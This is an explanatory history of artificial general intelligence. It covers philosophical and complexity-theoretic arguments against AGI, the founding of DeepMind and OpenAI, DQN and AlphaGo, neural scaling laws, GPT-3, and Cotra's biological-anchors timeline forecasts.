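The third premise is the most doubtful. It comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who proposed it in 1985 as a principle about the physical world. Landgrebe and Smith point out that it is a conjecture, not a theorem. If Penrose is right about the brain, the premise is false for ordinary computers. However, nobody has found a process in the brain that computers can't calculate. A simulation also might not need to follow every particle. Brains keep working while their molecules are jostled and replaced, so thought probably doesn't depend on the exact position of each one.

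Small errors would make a simulated brain drift away from the original. Turing addressed this problem in his reply to the argument that the nervous system is continuous. A digital computer can't predict exactly what a certain kind of continuous calculating machine will print when asked for the value of π. But it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a judge would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, a simulated brain only needs to behave in a way that a brain could.

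Another version of the argument doesn't depend on computers. Natural processes have already produced general intelligence from ordinary matter, and no known law of physics prevents people from arranging matter to the same effect. This is a good reason to think that AGI is possible in principle, though it is not a proof. It also doesn't show how or when AGI could be built, and even the most efficient method might require more resources than humanity will ever have.

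A program can exist even if an observer has no practical way to find it, and Turing gave an example. He wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they hadn't tried. The two main modern arguments against AGI are about whether anyone could find the right program.

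### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith first made their case at length in a 2022 book. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that nobody can model the relevant systems mathematically in a way that a computer could use. Their reasoning is as follows:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
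2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partly, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. Intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to be working.
5. So no computer program can reproduce that behaviour.

They call a system complex if it evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no stable set of possible states. They argue that such systems are also non-ergodic, which means that what happens to one case over a long time need not match the average over many cases.

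They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters to explain the difference. Each round of a bet multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average gain is 5% per round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins half the time loses about 5% per round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If players start with $100 and play 100 rounds, the expected amount per player is about $13,000, but the typical player ends up with about 52 cents.

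Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning, where the usual guarantees assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Human life keeps producing new situations, so they think this assumption will always fail. But a system without these guarantees may still succeed, and people also have to learn from a past that differs from the future. The bet is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of code can simulate it perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. Non-ergodicity alone therefore doesn't put human behaviour beyond computers.

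The argument therefore depends mostly on step 4. The evidence given for it is that disease or intoxicating drugs can disrupt thought by disturbing only part of the brain. This shows that human thought depends on the brain's parts, but an AGI might not need equivalents, just as aircraft fly without the feathers that birds need. An AGI has to match what people can do, which may not require a complete model of how they do it. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), suggests that learning systems might manage without a complete model by using computable probabilities to handle data from sources that are much harder to compute.

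Landgrebe and Smith also object to the simulation argument on practical grounds. Simulating a brain would require knowing the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. They add that an exact simulation would follow only one possible course of events and wouldn't predict an open environment. But each person also lives only one life and can't predict the environment either. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain can respond adequately to new situations without preparation. They also consider it entirely physical, and evolution produced it without a mathematical model.

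Landgrebe and Smith's public claims are stronger than this part of their argument. In the University at Buffalo press release *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith called AGI "beyond the boundary of what is even in principle achievable" and said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. The release also reports both men's view that no engineered machine could rival even a crow. In their 2026 paper, they write that "in-principle simulability" is compatible with their view, which is that no one can obtain the models. They could be right that no one ever will, but they haven't shown that it is impossible in principle.

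### The intractability proof and Guerzhoy's reply

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that finding a human-like program by machine learning is intractable, meaning the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of computing would be enough. They accept that such a program could exist, because they assume that human thought is a form of computation.

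They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. The data are pairs of situations and human behaviours. Dr. Ingenia must find a program, within some limit on its length, that has this property:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B_s is the set of things a person might do in that situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can shrink as the length n of the situation descriptions grows, but not too quickly. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing works 5% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. Dr. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time.

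The proof uses a known hard problem called Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Someone has a supply of examples, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does meaningfully better than tossing a coin. The problem is to decide which.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions in the field.
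3. Suppose that some method could solve Dr. Ingenia's problem quickly.
4. Give that method the labelled examples as if they were situations and behaviours, and test the resulting program on new examples.
5. If the program beats chance, a perfect program exists. If repeated attempts fail, it almost certainly doesn't. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so by step 2 there can be no such method.

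Step 4 contains an assumption about the data. Perfect-vs-Chance can involve any distribution of examples that a computer can generate efficiently, so the proof requires a learning method that works on all of them. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on the one that describes human behaviour.

This is the main point of *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024). Guerzhoy observes that the same proof would apply to classifying photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, yet a neural network learned to do this in 2012. The proof would even "prove" that no program could learn whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey. A type of problem can be intractable in general and still include many easy cases.

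Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method could use. For example, chess players' moves follow the rules of chess. Some distributions are unlearnable, such as those produced by cryptographic functions, which are designed to scramble their input. Turing's number program was an early example of the same difficulty. But Van Rooij and colleagues don't show that human behaviour resembles these distributions.

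Guerzhoy thinks that anyone trying to repair the proof would first need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. They would also have to consider a learning method's inductive bias, the built-in tendencies that make it better at finding some patterns than others. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, reported on a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Practical learning methods do rely on such assumptions. Someone could instead look for a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can encrypt messages by hand with a secret key, for example, but an AGI wouldn't need to guess the key.

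Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands, though he notes that he hasn't proved the opposite. The theorem's low standard for success is another reason to doubt it, since even a phone's word suggestions match what people type far more often than random guesses would. Van Rooij and colleagues expect AI systems to seem human-like in easy tests and fail in rigorous ones. Their theorem is about how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success at any fixed level of complexity can't strictly refute it. But such success suggests that human behaviour is not among the unlearnable cases.

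Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. He has since added an argument from evolution. If physical processes can't produce human-level language in a feasible time, its appearance on Earth was astronomically unlikely, unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false. This argument is suggestive, but it doesn't directly contradict the theorem, because evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour. Van Rooij and Guest continued to rely on the theorem in a 2026 paper warning psychologists about AI.

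Van Rooij told the Dutch trade publication Computable that creating AGI with human-level cognition is "impossible". Her paper makes the narrower claim that AGI is possible in principle but not feasible.

### Who held these views

Philosophers, including Lucas, Dreyfus, Searle and Smith, made most of these arguments. Fjelland is an emeritus professor of physics and philosophy, Penrose is a mathematical physicist, and Jefferson was a neurosurgeon. Van Rooij and colleagues, who include cognitive scientists and computer scientists, don't think AGI is impossible in principle.

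Dreyfus's criticism had some support within AI research. Terry Winograd, who wrote the celebrated program about blocks on a table, later agreed with much of it. In 1986 he and Fernando Flores argued in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* that computers cannot understand language. Their conclusion, like Searle's, leaves open how well a machine might perform.

Other prominent doubts from scientists, such as Claude Shannon's and those in the Lighthill report, were about methods and dates. Guerzhoy finds a similar pattern in recent criticism of language models, much of which is about method, specifically whether the models can learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data.

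The published arguments give little support to the common story that experts once thought AGI impossible. Some people did argue this, but they were mainly from outside AI research, and several of the best known were denying the possibility of something narrower. Published arguments can't show what the many researchers who never wrote about the question believed. Surveys are better evidence of that, especially those that let people answer "never".

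## The first companies founded to build AGI, 1997–2018

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where he argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could start an arms race too fast for diplomacy to control. He meant AI that could match the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and replace people in almost any industrial or military job. It didn't have to be conscious or work like a brain. His definition is close to several now in use, but the term did not spread at the time.

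Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg independently came up with the same term about five years later. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that he was co-editing a book on ambitious AI projects with the working title "Real AI". He thought this would be too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel wasn't very fond of it but liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI" already had a philosophical meaning, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to the people who had built programs like Deep Blue. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, though IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives 2007.

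Legg had worked for Goertzel at Webmind, a New York company that tried to build a thinking machine and collapsed in 2001. DeepMind, which Legg later co-founded, had the same goal and was the first such company to attract a large buyer.

### A goal that researchers kept quiet about

In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel admitted that a main aim of his attempt to turn AGI into a field was to make it easier to find money and volunteers for his own projects. His collaborator Bruce Klein, who was mostly interested in human immortality, had tried to raise money from investors and found it very hard, so they decided to make the subject more respectable first. In 2006 they held a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, at their own expense. The first full AGI conference followed at the University of Memphis in 2008.

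At the workshop, Goertzel concluded that many AI researchers were secretly interested in AGI but feared for their reputations. His conclusion is useful evidence about researchers' silence on AGI in the 1990s, but we can't use it to estimate how common this interest was because he had recruited the participants from his own small social network.

Some prominent people were openly doubtful. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote "The Singularity Isn't Near" with the computer scientist Mark Greaves in 2011. They were answering the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected a "singularity", a period of extremely fast technological change driven by machines smarter than people, around 2045. Their argument was roughly this:

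1. Faster computers are not enough for human-level AI. It also needs new software.
2. Writing that software requires a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.
3. The more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated it turns out to be, which slows them down. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".
4. So progress in computer hardware is a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive.

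Allen and Greaves allowed that a singularity might happen one day, but they expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether it was near. The weakest step in their argument is the claim that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. People built useful steam engines before they had a good theory of heat, and a program that learns might acquire abilities its designers don't understand.

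The roboticist Alan Winfield made a more extreme comparison in the *Guardian* in 2014, saying that the gap between existing AI and human-level AI was as wide as the gap between current space flight and practical faster-than-light travel. He was describing the size of an engineering gap and did not argue that nobody could ever close it, though the comparison can suggest that AGI is impossible, since most physicists think faster-than-light travel is.

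Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. His point was about timing and priorities, since Mars could one day become overpopulated. Ng was not hostile to the goal itself. In a later letter to readers, *Artificial General Intelligence*, he called building AGI one of the grandest challenges of our time and recalled helping to organise a workshop on human-level AI in the mid-2000s.

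These three statements show how far away AGI seemed to well-informed people, including one who had once hoped to work on it. None of the statements rules out AGI in principle.

### DeepMind finds its investors

Legg met the neuroscientist and former games designer Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009. They founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. They planned to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve humanity's other problems.

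In a 2011 interview, Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. He later told TIME that he had first settled on 2028 around the turn of the century, after reading one of Kurzweil's books. He said the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought he was "pretty crazy". When he interviewed job applicants, he talked about how soon AGI might come and watched their reactions, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". He wanted employees who could think comfortably about technology that didn't exist yet.

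The founders had to find investors with similar tastes. Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference for people interested in Kurzweil's ideas. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a history of the two companies' relationship, the lecture was mainly an excuse to get a minute with the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis told the audience that AI researchers should study the brain's "software", such as how it replays experiences during sleep to learn general lessons.

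Thiel and Hassabis, a former child prodigy, were both keen chess players. At a party at Thiel's house, Hassabis talked about the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same points but have different strengths. Thiel agreed to meet the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider, which cites the *New York Times*.

AGI's poor reputation helped with Thiel. A LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about Hassabis and DeepMind, reports that Thiel was comfortable investing partly because the idea was contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped investing more because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre, and it is hard to reconcile with Legg's memories of job applicants. But neural networks had won a major image-recognition contest that year, and large companies were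 starting to compete for the few people who knew how to build them.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. The price was about $500 million according to a review of Mallaby's book on the site AI Book Review, though some press reports at the time put it higher. DeepMind kept some independence and its London headquarters. Hassabis was not enthusiastic about joining Google, but he disliked fundraising and the company was running short of money. DeepMind had no significant product, so Google was mostly paying for its researchers and what they might do next. A month earlier, they had released a paper about a program that learned to play Atari games on its own.

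### Learning Atari games from the screen

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind tested the first version of their program, called a deep Q-network (DQN), on seven video games in 2013, and published results for 49 games in the journal *Nature* in 2015. The program received the last four images from the screen, the score, and a list of possible joystick moves, but no description of objects such as balls or enemies.

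DQN uses a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future score it can expect if it makes move *a* in situation *s*. It improves these estimates by a rule called Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the situation that follows, and "max" means that the best available next move a′ is used. The discount γ, set to 0.99, makes later points count slightly less. The learning rate α controls how far each experience shifts the estimate.

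In *Breakout*, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose DQN estimates that moving left is worth 0.50. It moves left and scores nothing, but estimates that its best next move is worth 0.80. The number in the brackets is 0 + 0.99 × 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.292. If α is 0.1, the estimate for moving left rises to about 0.53. Over many games, these updates raise the estimates for the earlier moves that made it possible to break a brick.

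A neural network can't store a separate number for every possible screen, so DQN adjusts the network's connections to push its estimates in the right direction. Training repeats these steps:

1. Usually make the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes make a random one.
2. Store what happened in a memory of up to a million recent experiences.
3. Pick a random batch from this memory and apply the learning rule to it.
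4. Every so often, update a second copy of the network, which supplies the estimates for the next move.

Earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks had often been unstable. Consecutive screens are very similar, so a network trained only on the latest ones can lose what it had learned about the rest of the game. The random batches reduce this problem and resemble the replay during sleep that Hassabis had described in 2010. The second copy of the network stops the targets from shifting after every small adjustment.

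DQN beat the best earlier learning programs on 43 of the 49 games. Mnih and colleagues also compared it with a professional games tester, on a scale where 0% is the score from random play and 100% is the tester's score. In *Breakout*, random play scored about 2 points, the tester 32 and DQN 401. DQN reached at least 75% on 29 games, but its results varied enormously:

| Game | DQN's result (tester = 100%) |
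| --- | --- |
| *Video Pinball* | 2,539% |
| *Boxing* | 1,707% |
| *Breakout* | 1,327% |
| *Pong* | 132% |
| *Space Invaders* | 121% |
| *Seaquest* | 25% |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 13% |
| *Private Eye* | 2% |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0% |

The program did best at games that reward quick reactions and give points often. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a gap and avoid a skull to reach a key, which gives the first points. Random moves almost never reach it. If every reward and every estimate is zero, the number in the brackets is zero too, and the program learns nothing.

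DQN was much more general than Deep Blue, because the same method with the same settings learned dozens of games. But each game needed a new network trained from scratch. A network trained on *Breakout* could not play *Pong*, even though both games use a paddle and a ball. Training took the equivalent of about 38 days of continuous play per game, while the human tester had practised each game for about two hours.

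In his 2011 interview, Legg had said that human-level AI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw input and transfer its understanding from one game to another. DQN largely met the first condition but transferred nothing between games. In 2017, researchers at the AI company Vicarious showed how narrow this kind of learning could be. They trained a later DeepMind algorithm on *Breakout*, and its performance collapsed when they moved the paddle slightly higher on the screen.

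### AlphaGo and the ten-year estimate

Go was the best-known game that computers still played badly. A player has around 250 possible moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and games last longer. Computers can't search every line of play, and nobody had managed to write a good rule for judging who is ahead.

AlphaGo learned to make these judgements. DeepMind first trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time. The network then improved by playing against versions of itself. A second network learned to estimate the chance of winning from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo used the first network to choose which moves to explore and the second, along with quick simulated games, to judge the resulting positions.

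AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Lee had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1.

Specialists were surprised too. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest earlier Go programs, had guessed in 2014 that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap. DeepMind's *Nature* paper also described beating a professional as something people had thought was at least a decade away. The specialists' forecasts for Go were about eight years too late, whereas Herbert Simon's forecast for chess had been thirty years too early. But one game can't establish that experts were generally too cautious. Earlier Go programs had mostly come from small teams, and few people could have known how much money and computing power Google would put into Go.

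AlphaGo also weakened James Lighthill's 1973 complaint that game programs succeed because people put human experience into them. The first version relied on human games, but AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules and played against itself. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

Even so, Go suits this method unusually well. Both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and it is always clear who won. A computer can play millions of practice games quickly without hurting anyone. Someone running a business or treating a patient has none of these advantages. AlphaGo couldn't hold a conversation about Go or do any other job. Its win was good evidence that learning and search could solve a problem that programmers had failed to solve for decades, but it gave little indication of how to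 build a system that could do many kinds of work.

### OpenAI's private and public goals

Google's purchase of DeepMind worried some people who took AGI seriously. In May 2015, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed the entrepreneur Elon Musk to say that people would almost certainly develop AI, and that it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a non-profit but pay its researchers like a start-up.

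In June 2015 Altman proposed in an email to Musk that the new lab's mission should be "to create the first general AI", and Musk agreed. Their emails became public after Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its founding purpose.

OpenAI's public announcement that December was more restrained. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the founders, wrote that the non-profit would advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, without needing to make money. They discussed the possible benefits and dangers of "human-level AI" but said it was hard to predict when it might come within reach. They did not use the term AGI, perhaps because serious researchers still found it embarrassing, though this isn't clear from the emails.

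The wording became more explicit over the next two years:

| Date | Where | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2015 | Altman's email to Musk | Create the first general AI |
| December 2015 | Launch post | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity |
| 2017 | OpenAI's website | Build safe AGI and distribute its benefits widely |
| April 2018 | Charter | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

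OpenAI's charter gave AGI its now well-known economic definition. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so safely. If a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

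The charter also changed what OpenAI promised about openness. In the launch post, Brockman and Sutskever had said that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The charter said that safety and security concerns would probably reduce publication in future. Altman sent Musk a draft of the charter a week before its release, and Musk replied that it sounded fine.

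### Recruits, money and Google

The emails suggest that the founders expected the goal to help them hire. In his first proposal, Altman assumed they could attract many of the best fifty researchers in the field. On the day OpenAI launched, he warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff. Musk answered that they would either get the best people in the world or lose to DeepMind.

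Openness also helped with recruiting. In January 2016 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, not that OpenAI had to share the science. But he thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". The later warning in the charter was therefore less of a change of position than it looked from outside.

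Before OpenAI's launch, Musk rejected a plan to announce $100 million in funding because it would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment and offered to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI later said it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

Countering Google remained a theme. Musk's lawsuit describes OpenAI as a planned counterweight to Google and DeepMind. The lawsuit was written to win a case, but emails from the time support this claim. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news.

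The emails also need some caution, because both sides in a legal dispute chose which ones to publicise, and someone asking Musk for money had a good reason to emphasise his fear of Google. But in September 2017, when the founders were arguing over who would control a proposed for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", whether under Hassabis or under Musk. That they argued about this in private suggests that they thought someone might really build AGI and weren't using the term only as a slogan.

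By then the founders had concluded that AGI would need far more computing power than a charity could afford. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, but the others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. In December he wrote that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%." He thought even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and OpenAI needed billions per year. Microsoft made its first billion-dollar investment in OpenAI seven months later.

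## Scaling language models and experts' changes of mind, 2018–2023

OpenAI's founders wanted far more computing power, but nobody knew what they would gain from it. Work on language models soon provided a partial answer. OpenAI's first GPT, in 2018, had about 100 million parameters, the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. All three learned by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large collection of text, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 were each mostly a bigger version of the model before.

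### What a scaling law claims

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, then measured each one's prediction error, or "loss", on new text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With plenty of data and training, it followed a simple power law:

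L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a cut of about 16%. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which means the model typically gives the right token a probability of 10%. With 15 billion parameters, the loss falls to 1.93 and the typical probability rises to about 14%.

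Returns to scale diminish steeply. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. A similar law for computing power has an exponent of only 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing, even if developers use it in the best way. The regularity of the results impressed people. The law for model size held over six orders of magnitude, and changing a network's shape while keeping its size fixed changed the loss by only a few per cent. A company could therefore estimate the loss of a very expensive model from cheap ones.

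Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory of why the laws hold, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls the reason unclear. The laws also have to fail eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues found that their equations contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the trends to break by that point.

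Part of their advice turned out to be wrong much sooner. They recommended using extra computing power mainly to make models larger, so that a model trained with ten times the computing power would have 5.5 times the parameters but use only 1.8 times the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd, because their exponent for data (0.095) is larger than the one for parameters. They reasoned that big models learn more from each token, so it is efficient to build a very large model and stop training it early.

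Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times when the computing budget grows tenfold. They attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the schedule by which a network makes smaller adjustments as training goes on. Results are best when that schedule matches the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it was. Many of their models were also very small.

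Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their conclusion by building a model called Chinchilla with the same computing budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla beat both of the larger models on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, which was over seven points better than Gopher. The revised law has a separate term for each source of error:

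L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and E is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found the original confidence intervals for these constants implausibly narrow, but still supported the advice to scale size and data together. The 2020 exponents described one way of training and changed when researchers found a better one about two years later.

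### Why GPT-3 changed opinions

A scaling law can predict the next model's loss, a measure of its error, but not its abilities, such as whether it will be able to add. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this gap and suggested that smooth progress in loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, looked for such changes in GPT-3. Without changing any of its parameters, they usually gave the model 10 to 100 solved examples of a task, followed by a new case to complete. With this "few-shot" method, GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition, 80% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. A version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit sums right. GPT-3 probably hadn't memorised the answers, since a search of the training data found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit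 additions. It also made human-looking mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1.

GPT-3 correctly answered 65% of a set of analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, on which applicants had averaged 57%. In another test, about 80 people tried to tell short news articles written by GPT-3 from real ones and were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. But it was poor at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it could almost never unscramble a word spelled backwards.

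Scoring helps explain the jump in arithmetic, because a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time will get a whole five-digit answer right about 8% of the time. If its accuracy per digit rises to 95%, that figure rises to 77%, a leap that a user who needs correct sums will notice. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many apparent leaps in ability come from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring.

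GPT-3 was often worse than specialised programs, but it was unusually general. DeepMind's Atari program had needed a new network and weeks of play for each game, while the same GPT-3 model could attempt translation, arithmetic and trivia when given a few examples of each, though its makers had not designed it for any of these tasks. This was the first strong evidence that making a language model bigger might also increase the range of tasks it could do, and it led people to ask how much bigger a model would have to be to do everything a person can.

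### The biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to answer this in 2020 by comparing AI with brains. Her target was transformative AI, which she pictured as a system able to do almost any job that a person can do remotely, especially scientific research. The biggest unknown was how much computing it would take to train one. She used six rival estimates, or "anchors":

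| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | What one brain computes between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that practises on tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with tasks lasting from minutes to days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with tasks lasting from weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
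| Evolution | Everything that animals' nervous systems have computed since they evolved | 10% |

According to a guide to the model by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, the last 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The "horizon" is how long a network has to work before it finds out whether it did well. Here is a simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, using values typical of the model:

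1. A human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Allow ten times as many, in case AI is less efficient, which makes 10¹⁶.
2. Use a scaling law to estimate how many practice attempts a network of that size needs. The answer is about 22 trillion.
3. Suppose each attempt lasts 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Training then takes 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 7 × 10³³ operations, more than 20 billion times as many as GPT-3 took.
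4. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so the training would have cost $70,000 trillion.
5. Assume that a dollar buys twice as many operations every two and a half years, and that better algorithms make each operation 30% more useful every year. The cost falls to about $100 billion in 2045.
6. Find the year when the falling cost meets the largest amount anyone would be willing to spend, which also rises over time.

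Cotra did this for every anchor, with wide ranges for the uncertain numbers, and combined the results. She estimated about a 15% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, with a median arrival date of about 2050. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

Her colleague Holden Karnofsky defended the model in *Forecasting transformative AI: the "biological anchors" method in a nutshell* (2021) and listed reasons it might be too optimistic. The most important is that computing power may not be the bottleneck, because it may be prohibitively hard to find a way to give an AI system trillions of attempts at something like scientific research. Many critics told him that no amount of trial and error would produce human reasoning without fundamentally new ideas. Karnofsky replied that new ideas may well be necessary, but that researchers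 would have decades to find them.

Others thought Cotra's model was too cautious or built on the wrong foundations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2021 that the amount of computing the brain uses is almost useless for predicting how much AI will need, because AI will work differently. He expected researchers to find a better method long before 2050. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that most of the model's complexity was irrelevant, since its forecast depended on computing continuing to get cheaper. He also pointed out that Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on one paper about classifying images.

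### Cotra's revision, and her largest error

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. Her probability for 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. She had several reasons:

- She lowered the bar. An AI system that automates most AI research might be enough, because it could speed up the invention of systems that do everything else.
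- That kind of system might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so training on short tasks could be enough.
- Deep learning could have stopped improving with scale between 2020 and 2022, and it hadn't.
- She had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, which is worth about eight years of falling prices.
- Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected.

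Only the third and fifth are news about AI progress. The rest came from rethinking or correcting a mistake, so even a careful forecaster's change of mind is only partly evidence about the technology.

Chinchilla, by contrast, pushed her forecast later. Her model fixed the size of the network in advance, and Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that a network of a given size needs more data than she had assumed. Some readers found the later forecast perverse, because the discovery made models cheaper to improve. Chinchilla implies a later date for AGI if AGI needs a brain-sized network, but an earlier one if it needs a certain level of performance.

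Cotra was also surprised that companies had not found more commercial uses for language models and counted this as a reason for longer timelines. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later.

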